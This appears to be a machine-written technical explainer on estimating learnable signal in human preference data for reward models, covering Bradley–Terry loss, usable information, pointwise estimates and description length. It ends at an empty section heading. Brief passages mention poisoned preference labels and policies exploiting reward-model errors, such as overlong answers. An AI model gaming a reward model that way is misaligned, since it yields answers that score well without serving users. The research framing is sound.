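# Estimating learnable signal in human preference datasets for reward modelling

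## Preference data, reward models and the question of learnable signal

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train reward models because nobody has written a formula for answer quality that a computer could optimise. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers, so developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to improve the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

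The choices are noisy. Two people shown the same pair of answers may choose differently, and so may one person on two different days. A reward model can learn only the part of the variation in the labels that follows from the text, which is called the learnable signal. Its size matters partly because labels are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000.

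### One pair, from prompt to training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians with the same title as the textbook, takes its running example from PRISM. In this dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on 21 language models. In the example, a user asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answers only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the recorded choice make up a preference pair.

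Even here, the label doesn't record why the person chose the answer. Zuma left office in 2018, so they may have chosen it because it was correct. They may also have preferred a full sentence to two words, or liked the caution. The label is also relative. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong, and the "chosen" one is then only the less wrong of the two.

Developers usually discard some of the preference information that annotators provide. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper behind one of the most used datasets, Bai, Jones and colleagues let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer. They then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight as binary labels. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes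 reducing preferences to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer as common practice, because the resulting data are easy to optimise against.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from a pretrained language model, remove the final layer (the one that predicts the next word) and put in a layer that outputs a single number. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, 4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of that list:

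$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts them, and normally the rest of the network too, until the scores fit the labels.

What links scores to labels is a rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $y_w$ for the answer that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability of that outcome to the logistic function of the score difference:

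$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If the Ramaphosa answer scores one point higher than the Zuma answer, the model predicts that people choose it 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Preference pairs therefore cannot fix an absolute scale, and a score of 4 on one prompt may not mean the same as a score of 4 on another.

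Training then minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss. It is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the label that the person actually recorded, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. Many papers write it in a longer form. Call the answers A and B, let $h$ be 1 if the person preferred A and 0 otherwise, and let $p = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$. The loss for the pair is then

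$$\ell(h,p) = -\big(h\log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)\big)$$

The two expressions are equal for every pair because $\sigma(-z) = 1-\sigma(z)$. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the longer form to rank chatbots from public votes. It fits one coefficient to each chatbot, whereas a reward model computes a score for each answer.

Once trained, the reward model stands in for the people. In the standard procedure the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy $\pi$ near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

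$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on this difference. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and use best-of-$N$ sampling, which samples $N$ answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A third method, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy directly to the pairs without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with a score computed from the policy's own probabilities, so the question of what can be learned from the labels arises there as well.

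### Entropy, bits and accuracy

To say how much signal a set of labels holds, one needs a unit. Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome with probability $p$ as $-\log_2 p$ bits. Heads on a fair coin carries one bit of surprise. An outcome with probability one quarter carries two bits, and a certain outcome none. Entropy is the average surprise. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$ it is

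$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has zero.

A preference label is a coin of this kind, and its bias depends on something quite trivial, the order in which the dataset lists the answers. If the file always puts the winner first, the label is always "first": its entropy is zero and there is nothing left to predict. If the winner comes first in 90% of rows, a program that ignores the text entirely will be right 90% of the time. Randomising the order removes this. Each answer then has an even chance of coming first, the label is a fair coin to anyone who has not seen the text, and its entropy is exactly one bit. (A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each answer separately and so cannot exploit the order anyway. A network that takes both answers in one input can.)

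Without the text, the best possible prediction is 50%, which gives a loss of one bit per label. A reward model's cross-entropy loss, computed with base-2 logarithms, can be compared directly with this baseline. If the model assigns a probability of 73% to the answer that won, its loss on that pair is 0.45 bits. If it assigns 73% to the answer that lost, its loss is 1.89 bits. If the average loss over unseen pairs is 0.8 bits, using the text has reduced the loss by 0.2 bits per label. Usable information, the main measure in what follows, is a more careful version of this reduction.

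Most papers report held-out accuracy instead, the share of unseen pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Accuracy is easier to read, but it ignores confidence. Two reward models can both be right on 70% of pairs and have very different losses. If the first always gives a probability of 70% to the answer it scores higher, its loss is 0.88 bits, slightly better than the 1 bit it would get by ignoring the text and giving each answer 50%. If the second always gives 99%, its loss is about 2 bits, because the loss on each wrong pair is more than six bits. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two answers may not care about the difference. It matters more when the size of the score gap is used to train a policy, and for that reason Bai and colleagues interpret the gap as a probability.

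A third measure, AUC, suits the slightly different task of finding flipped labels. Suppose someone has flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset and a program gives every pair a suspicion score. A program that flags nothing is 95% accurate but finds none of the flipped pairs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen intact one. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect separation, however rare the flipped pairs are, and it doesn't require a threshold for flagging pairs.

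### Where the public pairs come from

Four sources supply much of the data in public research, and "preference" means something different in each of them.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 question-and-answer forums on Reddit. Its labels are inferred from Reddit's vote counts and posting times, not from people comparing the two comments directly. According to Stanford's dataset card, the later comment counts as preferred if it has the higher score despite having had less time to collect votes.

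For HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold conversations with Anthropic's models and choose between two replies at each turn. The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. In a further 44,000, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

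The preference labels in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) come from GPT-4 rather than people. The dataset contains 63,967 instructions, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and comparing the scores yields about 340,000 pairs. Users of the dataset form pairs in different ways. One common recipe, which Lambert describes, pairs the top-scoring answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one.

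LMArena is a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had gathered more than 3 million votes by 2025. Far fewer can be used to train a reward model, which needs the text of the prompts and answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of 1.8 million votes that lacks this text, though the site's operators have also released smaller sets that include it. Anyone who wants only pairs with a preferred answer must also decide how to handle the ties and "both are bad" votes.

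### Four questions about the same labels

If we conclude that preference data are good because a reward model does clearly better than chance on unseen pairs, we conflate four questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

One question is how accurately an ideal predictor, with unlimited data and computing power, could predict the labels from the text. If 70 of every 100 people would choose one answer over the other, no predictor of a single person's vote can be right more than 70% of the time on average, or bring its average loss on that pair below 0.88 bits. The remaining error comes from disagreement between people, so a bigger network won't remove it. Datasets rarely show this limit directly. With only one label per pair, a 70-30 split looks the same as unanimous agreement.

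A second question is how much of the signal a given model family can extract, since real reward models are not ideal predictors. A model family is the set of predictors that a learner can reach, for example every fine-tuned version of one pretrained network. A large network may have learned that Zuma left office and use that fact to predict the vote. A small one may lack the fact and still predict the same vote from the length of the answers. If the pair is two long mathematical proofs, one with a false step in the middle, the text fully determines which is correct, but the small network may do no better than chance. Any estimate of learnable signal therefore applies to a dataset and a model family together. With balanced labels, it cannot exceed the signal that the text contains in principle, but it can be much lower.

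Neither question concerns whether the labels are right. A reward model is meant to learn a particular verdict, the target judgement, which the recorded label may not match. Suppose someone swaps every label in a dataset, so that each winner becomes the loser. The entropy is still one bit. A reward model learns the swapped labels exactly as well as the originals (its scores just change sign), and its accuracy on swapped test pairs is the same. Every measure of signal is unchanged, but the reward model now scores the worse answer higher. Something close to this could happen with HH-RLHF, where a developer who took the choices from the provocation task at face value would train a reward model to favour harm.

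Ordinary errors are less regular than a full swap. Some departures from the target judgement are label noise, which cannot be predicted from the text, such as a worker's misclick. Others are label bias, which follows a pattern in the text that a reward model learns along with everything else. If workers tend to favour long answers whatever their quality, length becomes part of the learnable signal. Someone may also have poisoned the labels, altering them on purpose to change what the reward model learns. Deciding which departures count as errors requires a target, and the target is itself open to dispute. Liu and colleagues ask whether it should be the average person's preference, that of a subgroup, or that of each user separately. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis for human values at all as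 only a presumption of the field.

Finally, good labels and an accurate reward model still don't guarantee that a policy trained on that reward model will behave well. Liu and colleagues distinguish the true usefulness $u(x,y)$ of an answer, which nobody observes, from the learned score $\hat r(x,y)$. Held-out accuracy tests $\hat r$ on the kind of answers that the dataset contains. Training then moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which may be rare in the dataset or absent from it. An error in $\hat r$ that hardly matters on average can matter a great deal for those answers. Suppose length helped a little to predict the labels in a dataset where no answer was longer than a page. The policy could write five pages, and no held-out pair would have tested how the reward model scores an answer that long. Best-of-$N$ sampling carries the same risk without further training, since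 a larger $N$ gives more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

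## How usable information is defined and estimated

### Information that a model cannot use

Suppose an army intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, these messages contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But an observer with an ordinary computer and no key learns almost nothing from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to motivate a measure of information that depends on the observer's abilities.

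Shannon's own measure of what an input $X$ reveals about a label $Y$ is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

which is the entropy of the label minus the average entropy that remains once an ideal observer has seen the input. Encryption is reversible, so it leaves this quantity unchanged. More generally, no computation on $X$ can raise its mutual information with $Y$, a result known as the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues think this property suits the study of communication channels but not machine learning. A neural network works by turning raw text or pixels into features from which a simple final layer can predict the label, and by the inequality those features can't have more mutual information with the label than the raw input had.

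The same thing can happen to preference data without any encryption. If someone translated a dataset into a language that a pretrained network had barely seen, an ideal reader could still work out which answers people preferred, but a reward model built from that network would do much worse than on the original.

### The definitions

Let a predictor $f$ take an input $x$ and return a probability for each label, and write $f[x](y)$ for the probability that it gives to label $y$. The predictor can also receive an empty input, written $\varnothing$. A model family $\mathcal{V}$ is a set of such predictors. Xu and colleagues define two entropies for it:

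$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is therefore the smallest average loss that any member of the family can achieve without the input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$ is the smallest with it. Both averages run over the whole population that the dataset samples. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

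$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Usable information equals mutual information if the family contains every possible function. If the family contains only linear predictors of a numerical label with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is the $R^2$ of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the label. In the encryption example, the encrypted messages contain almost no information about the plans that a family of ordinary language models can use, and decrypting the messages creates some.

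The definition requires the family to meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If any member of the family predicts $P$ for some input, the family must also contain a member that predicts $P$ for every input, including the empty one. This means a learner must always be free to ignore the input. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) state in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* that most neural networks easily meet the condition as long as fine-tuning can change all their parameters.

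Xu and colleagues prove three properties from this set-up. Usable information is never negative, because any predictor available without the input is also available with it. It is zero if the input and the label are independent. The third property, monotonicity, is that enlarging the family never raises either of the two entropies. This doesn't guarantee that a larger family has more usable information, because it may also predict better without the input. With balanced preference labels, however, the best loss without the text is one bit for any family that can predict 50%, so a larger family has at least as much usable information as a smaller one that it contains.

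A larger family may still do worse in practice, since it usually needs more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares reward models with general preference models, which take both answers and output a probability directly. Unlike reward models, general preference models can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). The paper then works through a toy case with $K$ answers in which the true preferences follow a score. An estimator of the scores pools the $K-1$ comparisons that involve each answer, while an unrestricted estimator has to learn each pair from that pair's annotations alone. With the same number of annotations, the error bound is looser for the unrestricted estimator. On a small dataset, the estimate of usable information could easily be lower for the larger family, even though the true value can only be equal or higher.

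Usable information is also a property of the best predictor in a family, which may not be the one a developer deploys. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophy paper that restates the definition, describes two systems with the same one bit of usable information, where one classifies everything correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

### Single examples and named features

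Ethayarajh and colleagues extended the measure to single examples. Let $g$ be the best predictor in the family without the input and $g'$ the best one with it. The pointwise usable information (PVI) of an example is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information (PVI) is the number of bits by which seeing $x$ reduces the surprisal of the recorded label $y$. Its average over the population equals usable information. Unlike the average, PVI can be negative for a single example, which happens when the model gives the recorded label a lower probability with the input than without it.

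An example's PVI depends on the distribution it is drawn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" with a positive label would probably have a different PVI in a set of restaurant reviews than in a set of film reviews. The same must hold for preference pairs. A pair in which the person preferred a refusal to an answer may have a high PVI among provocative prompts and a negative one among requests for cooking advice.

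Often the interesting question is how much the text adds to some simple feature, such as the length of the answers. Subtracting the usable information of one input from that of another is not a safe way to find out, because the inputs may overlap and the result may even be negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead take over a definition from earlier work by Hewitt and others. For a set of features $\mathcal{B}$ that one already has, conditional usable information is

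$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid \mathcal{B}) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid \mathcal{B}) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid \mathcal{B}\cup\{X\})$$

Researchers can estimate how much usable information a text adds beyond a set of features by comparing a model trained on the features alone with one trained on the features followed by the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for a dataset of social media posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The full text contained 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT, an early pretrained language model. When they removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. To test whether those words helped only because they signalled negative sentiment, they conditioned on the output of a sentiment classifier. The words still added 0.482 bits, so sentiment explained hardly any of their predictive power.

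For preference pairs, the feature might be the lengths of the two answers. Suppose a model given only the lengths has a loss of 0.93 bits, and one also given the text has a loss of 0.85. The text then adds 0.08 of the 0.15 bits of usable information, and the other 0.07 are available from length alone. Length isn't necessarily an artefact, since longer answers may win because they are more complete. The calculation can't distinguish this from a habit of picking whichever answer looks longer.

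Hiding part of the input is another way to look for artefacts. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) consists of sentence pairs, with labels recording whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence alone should not reveal the label, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it gave BERT 0.55 to 0.59 bits of usable information per example, depending on the label, compared with 1.06 to 1.31 bits for both sentences together. The crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences had left clues to the label in their wording. The same test on a preference dataset hides the prompt and shows the model only the two answers. If most of the usable information remains, the labels can mostly be predicted from features of the answers that have little to do with what the user asked.

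### What changes for preference pairs

For a preference dataset, the input $X$ is the prompt together with answers A and B, and the label $Y$ records which answer the person preferred. With the answers in random order, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is one bit, and usable information is therefore

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = 1 - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

and an estimate needs only the reward model's held-out loss. Machine learning software normally reports this loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm. One bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, so a held-out loss of $L$ nats gives an estimate of $1 - L/0.693$ bits. A loss of 0.60 nats, for example, is 0.866 bits, which leaves about 0.134 bits of usable information. A loss above 0.693 nats means that the reward model predicts the labels less well than a coin would.

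PVI also simplifies, to $1+\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gives the recorded label. It can't exceed one bit, but it has no lower limit. It is positive exactly when the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions in three language datasets turned from right to wrong at a PVI of about 0.5 bits. That threshold doesn't apply to preference pairs, where it is zero.

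There is a technical snag, which is that the Bradley–Terry model violates optional ignorance. Xu and colleagues don't treat preference data, and what follows is a derivation from their definition. Write the predicted probability that the answer listed first wins as

$$f[x,A,B] = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Swapping the answers changes the sign of the difference, and since $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$,

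$$f[x,B,A] = 1 - f[x,A,B]$$

Bradley–Terry reward models do not satisfy optional ignorance. A reward model can predict 0.8 for some pair, with a score gap of $\ln 4\approx 1.39$, so optional ignorance requires another reward model that predicts 0.8 for every pair in either order. No such model exists, because a reward model that predicts 0.8 for A listed before B must predict 0.2 for B listed before A. The only constant prediction a Bradley–Terry model can make is 0.5.

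The only constant prediction that matters here is 0.5, which a reward model makes when it gives every answer the same score. Its loss is then exactly one bit. The best reward model in the family can't do worse than this, so usable information is still at least zero. If the labels are unrelated to the text, no reward model can average below one bit, so usable information is exactly zero. Both properties depend on listing the two answers in random order. If a file always lists the winner first, the entropy of the label is zero, and a program that used that as the baseline would report negative usable information for every reward model, however good. The baseline for a Bradley–Terry model therefore has to be one bit, however the file orders the answers.

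Detecting that a prompt is difficult or rude also does not help a reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that whatever the prompt adds to both scores cancels in their difference. The prompt helps only if it changes which of the two answers looks better.

### Converting accuracy into bits

When a paper reports only a reward model's held-out accuracy, one can still estimate the usable information by assuming that the model is calibrated and equally confident on every pair. A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies, for example on 70% of the pairs where it is 70% confident. If its confidence is $a$ on every pair, its accuracy is also $a$ and its loss is the entropy $H(a)$, so the labels yield $1-H(a)$ bits.

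| Held-out accuracy | Loss in nats | Bits, if confidence is the same on every pair | Most bits that any calibrated predictor could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| 65% | 0.647 | 0.066 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.189 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.531 | 0.80 |

The numbers in the third column look small to readers used to accuracy. A reward model that is right on 70% of pairs removes only about an eighth of the uncertainty in the labels. The same gain in accuracy also adds more information when accuracy is already high. Going from 60% to 70% adds 0.09 bits, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.25 bits.

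Real reward models are more confident about some pairs than others, which raises the number of bits for a given accuracy. A calibrated predictor that gives its preferred label a 90% probability on half the pairs and 50% on the rest is also right 70% of the time, but it gains 0.27 bits. At the extreme, a predictor that gives the correct label a 100% probability on 40% of pairs and 50% on the rest has the same accuracy and gains 0.40 bits, which is the general upper limit, $2a-1$, in the last column. An accuracy of 70% therefore corresponds to anything from 0.119 to 0.40 bits for a calibrated predictor, and the usual conversion gives the lower end.

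Without calibration, the estimate has no lower bound. The reward model in the previous section that was right on 70% of pairs but always gave a probability of 99% had a loss of about two bits, which gives an estimate of minus one bit. The usable information of its family can't be negative, so the estimate is wrong. The model's overconfidence causes the error.

A simple repair is to divide all score gaps by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on a separate validation set. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, tune a temperature for each of their language models for this reason. In the example, a prediction of 99% corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6. Dividing that gap by 5.4 gives 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. The loss drops from 2 bits to 0.88 and the estimate rises from −1 to 0.119 bits, with no change in accuracy. For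 reward models, the repair is also legitimate in theory, because dividing every score by 5.4 is the same as dividing the final layer's weights by 5.4, so the rescaled model belongs to the same family. Without calibration, an estimate of usable information may be far too low, and a comparison of two datasets may instead reflect how overconfident the two reward models became.

### The procedure and its error

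Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate usable information and PVI together, in five steps.

1. Split the dataset into a training part and a held-out part from the same distribution.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained network on the training examples with the cross-entropy loss. The result stands in for $g'$, the best predictor with the input.
3. Replace every input with an empty string and fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on the same labels. This copy stands in for $g$ and can learn only how common each label is.
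4. For each held-out example, take the log-probability that each network gives to the recorded label and subtract, which gives the PVI.
5. Average the PVI over the held-out examples.

With a Bradley–Terry reward model and random order, step 3 is unnecessary because two empty answers get equal scores, which gives a prediction of 50% without any training. *DispaRisk* (2024), a method for auditing datasets for unfairness, adds a validation set taken from the training part and uses its loss to detect overfitting, so that the held-out part plays no role in deciding when to stop training.

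Xu and colleagues prove a bound for a slightly different estimate, $\hat I_{\mathcal{V}}$, which fits the predictors and measures their loss on one and the same sample $\mathcal{D}$. If all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$

$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat I_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \;\le\; 4\,\mathfrak{R}_{|\mathcal{D}|}(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

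The term $\mathfrak{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well they can correlate with random plus and minus signs on a sample of that size. It is low for simple families, such as linear predictors, and high for large networks that can memorise random labels, for which the bound guarantees very little.

Even the second term alone is too large to give useful error bars for preference data. Suppose a developer keeps all probabilities between 1% and 99%, so that $B$ is 6.6 bits, and sets $\delta$ to 0.05. The term is then about 0.33 bits with 10,000 pairs and about 0.10 bits with 100,000, while the signal may well be between 0.1 and 0.2 bits. The theorem does establish that the estimate converges for a family of limited complexity, a guarantee that many estimators of mutual information lack.

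Held-out data give better estimates of usable information than training data. A reward model's average loss on pairs it has not seen is an unbiased estimate of its true loss, which can't be lower than the best true loss in its model family. Subtracting the held-out loss from a fixed baseline of one bit therefore gives an estimate that is, on average, equal to or below the true usable information. An estimate from the training pairs tends to be too high, since a network that has memorised random labels appears to extract a full bit from each one.

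A calibrated reward model with 70% confidence on every pair has a loss of 0.51 bits when it is right and 1.74 bits when it is wrong, which gives a standard deviation of 0.56 bits per pair. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of the mean loss is 0.013 bits, about a tenth of the signal. This assumes independent pairs, but preference datasets often contain several pairs built from the same prompt. UltraFeedback has about five per instruction. Pairs that share an answer have related errors, so the real uncertainty is larger. If some of them are in the training part and others in the held-out part, the network may also have learned the score of a particular answer, which makes the labels look more predictable than they would be for new prompts. Splitting by prompt prevents this overlap, but errors within the held-out part are still related.

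The estimate may also be off because the network hasn't trained on enough pairs to come close to the best predictor, an error that the held-out data can't reveal. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest training on growing fractions of the data and checking whether the estimate levels off. On SNLI, 80% of the training data gave the same value on average as all of it. If the estimate is still rising with all the data, it describes what the family can learn from that many pairs, and more labels would increase it.

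### How reliable the estimates are

Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned four models on SNLI for ten epochs. For the first three epochs, estimates of usable information on the test set were similar across models. The estimates then diverged and fell, reaching their lowest at the tenth epoch, when test accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had become less certain of many correct labels well before they began to predict wrong ones, which raises the loss but doesn't change accuracy. It is therefore better to choose the stopping point by validation loss, because the checkpoint with the best accuracy may understate the usable information considerably.

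On SNLI, the PVI of a single example mostly reflects the example rather than the accidents of one training run. PVI estimates from different models had correlations above 0.80. Correlations were 0.877 to 0.895 across four runs of BERT with different random seeds, and around 0.75 between estimates after the first and tenth epochs. On CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the difference to CoLA having less usable information, and note that the correlation should be close to zero in a dataset with none.

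Two reward models will probably disagree about the PVI of individual preference pairs at least as much as models do on CoLA, because preference datasets tend to offer much less usable information than SNLI. SNLI gives BERT more than one bit per example out of a possible 1.58 (the entropy of three equally common labels), or about three quarters of the total. A preference dataset offers only 12% to 19% of the total if a calibrated reward model reaches 70% to 75% accuracy on it and is equally confident on every pair. The prediction rests on only two datasets, but it is easy to test by training the same reward model twice with different seeds and correlating the PVI values from the two runs. Average PVI over thousands of pairs is much less affected, because errors in single pairs largely cancel. Filtering a dataset by PVI, however, depends on the ranking of single pairs, so the stability of that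 ranking matters.

A low PVI is hard to interpret even when it is stable, because the label may be wrong or the model may have failed on a correct one. Ethayarajh and colleagues list the ten SNLI test examples with the lowest PVI for BERT. One pairs "An Asian woman dressed in a colorful outfit laughing" with the statement that the woman is not laughing, under the label "entailment". This is plainly a labelling error, with a PVI of −7.9 bits. Another pairs women enjoying table tennis with women playing ping pong, also labelled "entailment". This label is correct, but the PVI is even lower, at −8.7 bits, presumably because BERT failed to connect the two names for the game.

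In preference data, honest disagreement is a third cause of negative PVI. If 70% of people would choose answer A and a perfectly calibrated reward model predicts exactly that, the pair has a PVI of 0.49 bits when the annotator chose A and −0.74 bits when the annotator chose B. Three in ten such pairs therefore have a negative PVI even though no annotator made a mistake.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, compared PVI with human agreement on SNLI and the similar MultiNLI dataset, where five people had labelled each example. The correlations were positive but weak, at 0.34 and 0.32 respectively. The paper's main aim was to estimate PVI with less computation by avoiding fine-tuning. They prompt a language model with a few solved examples, once with the inputs and once with the inputs left blank, and compare the probabilities it gives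 the label. The estimates depended somewhat on which examples were in the prompt. Across different sets of examples, the median correlation between estimates was 0.71, but 23% of the correlations were below 0.3.

A more basic problem with in-context PVI is that it does not search for the predictor with the lowest loss, so its average may not estimate usable information at all. For GPT-3 on CoLA, Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 72%, with a mean PVI of 1.16 bits on correct predictions and −7.68 bits on incorrect ones. Those figures imply an overall average of about −1.3 bits, but usable information cannot be negative. Lu and colleagues treat the scores as relative. The scores may help to rank examples, but they are not suitable for stating how many bits of usable information a dataset contains.

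### Description length

Perez and colleagues measure a dataset by how far one can compress its labels. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have all the prompts and answers of a preference dataset, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time. Before each label, both of them train the same network on all the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its prediction to encode the next one. A label to which the network gives the probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. The total for $N$ labels is

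$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{\theta_n}(y_n\mid x_n)$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the network after training on the first $n-1$ labels. This total, the description length, is the area under the learning curve that shows how the loss on the next example falls as the training set grows.

Usable information depends only on the loss at the end of that curve. Suppose a reward model eventually reaches a loss of 0.85 bits per pair on each of two datasets of 10,000 preference pairs, so both have 0.15 bits of usable information per pair. The model reaches that loss after 1,000 pairs on the first dataset and after 9,000 on the second. If the loss is one bit until then, the description lengths are 8,650 and 9,850 bits, compared with 10,000 for labels sent without a model. A developer who can afford only 2,000 labels would therefore reach a loss of 0.85 bits on the first dataset but still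 be at one bit on the second.

Testing only with large amounts of training data has misled researchers before. Studies had disagreed about whether models answer HotpotQA questions, which each require two Wikipedia paragraphs, better when the questions are split into simpler ones. Perez and colleagues found that splitting clearly reduces the description length, but with a pretrained network the benefit shrank as the amount of training data approached the full dataset. Some earlier studies had tested only near the full dataset and concluded that splitting was of little use.

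Retraining after every label would take far too much computation, so Perez and colleagues send the labels in nine blocks. They encode the first 64 labels without a model, then retrain before each of the remaining eight blocks. They repeat this with five random seeds and report the mean. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that description length depends on the order of the examples, which makes it unsuitable as a measure of a dataset's difficulty. Shuffling and averaging over seeds removes much of that dependence, but description length per label also depends on the dataset's size. It is lower for a longer dataset because a better-trained model encodes more of the labels, so it only makes sense to compare datasets of equal size. Perez and colleagues also compare description lengths only when the learning algorithm is the same, because the absolute values mean little.

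Usable information seems a better default than description length for measuring how predictable a set of preference labels is. It requires one training run per seed instead of eight, and it doesn't vary with dataset size once the learning curve has levelled off. Description length is more informative when labels are scarce.

Neither measure captures how complicated the pattern in the labels is. A rule such as "prefer the longer answer" and a subtle judgement of factual accuracy might each contribute 0.1 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes finding the shortest description of the data for an observer with limited computing time. The description consists of a program plus whatever the program leaves unpredicted. The length of the program is the "epiplexity", and the length of the rest is the time-bounded entropy. Random bits have almost no epiplexity and high entropy. For preference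 labels, the length rule would need a very short program, and the judgement of accuracy would presumably need a long one.

### Dataset cartography

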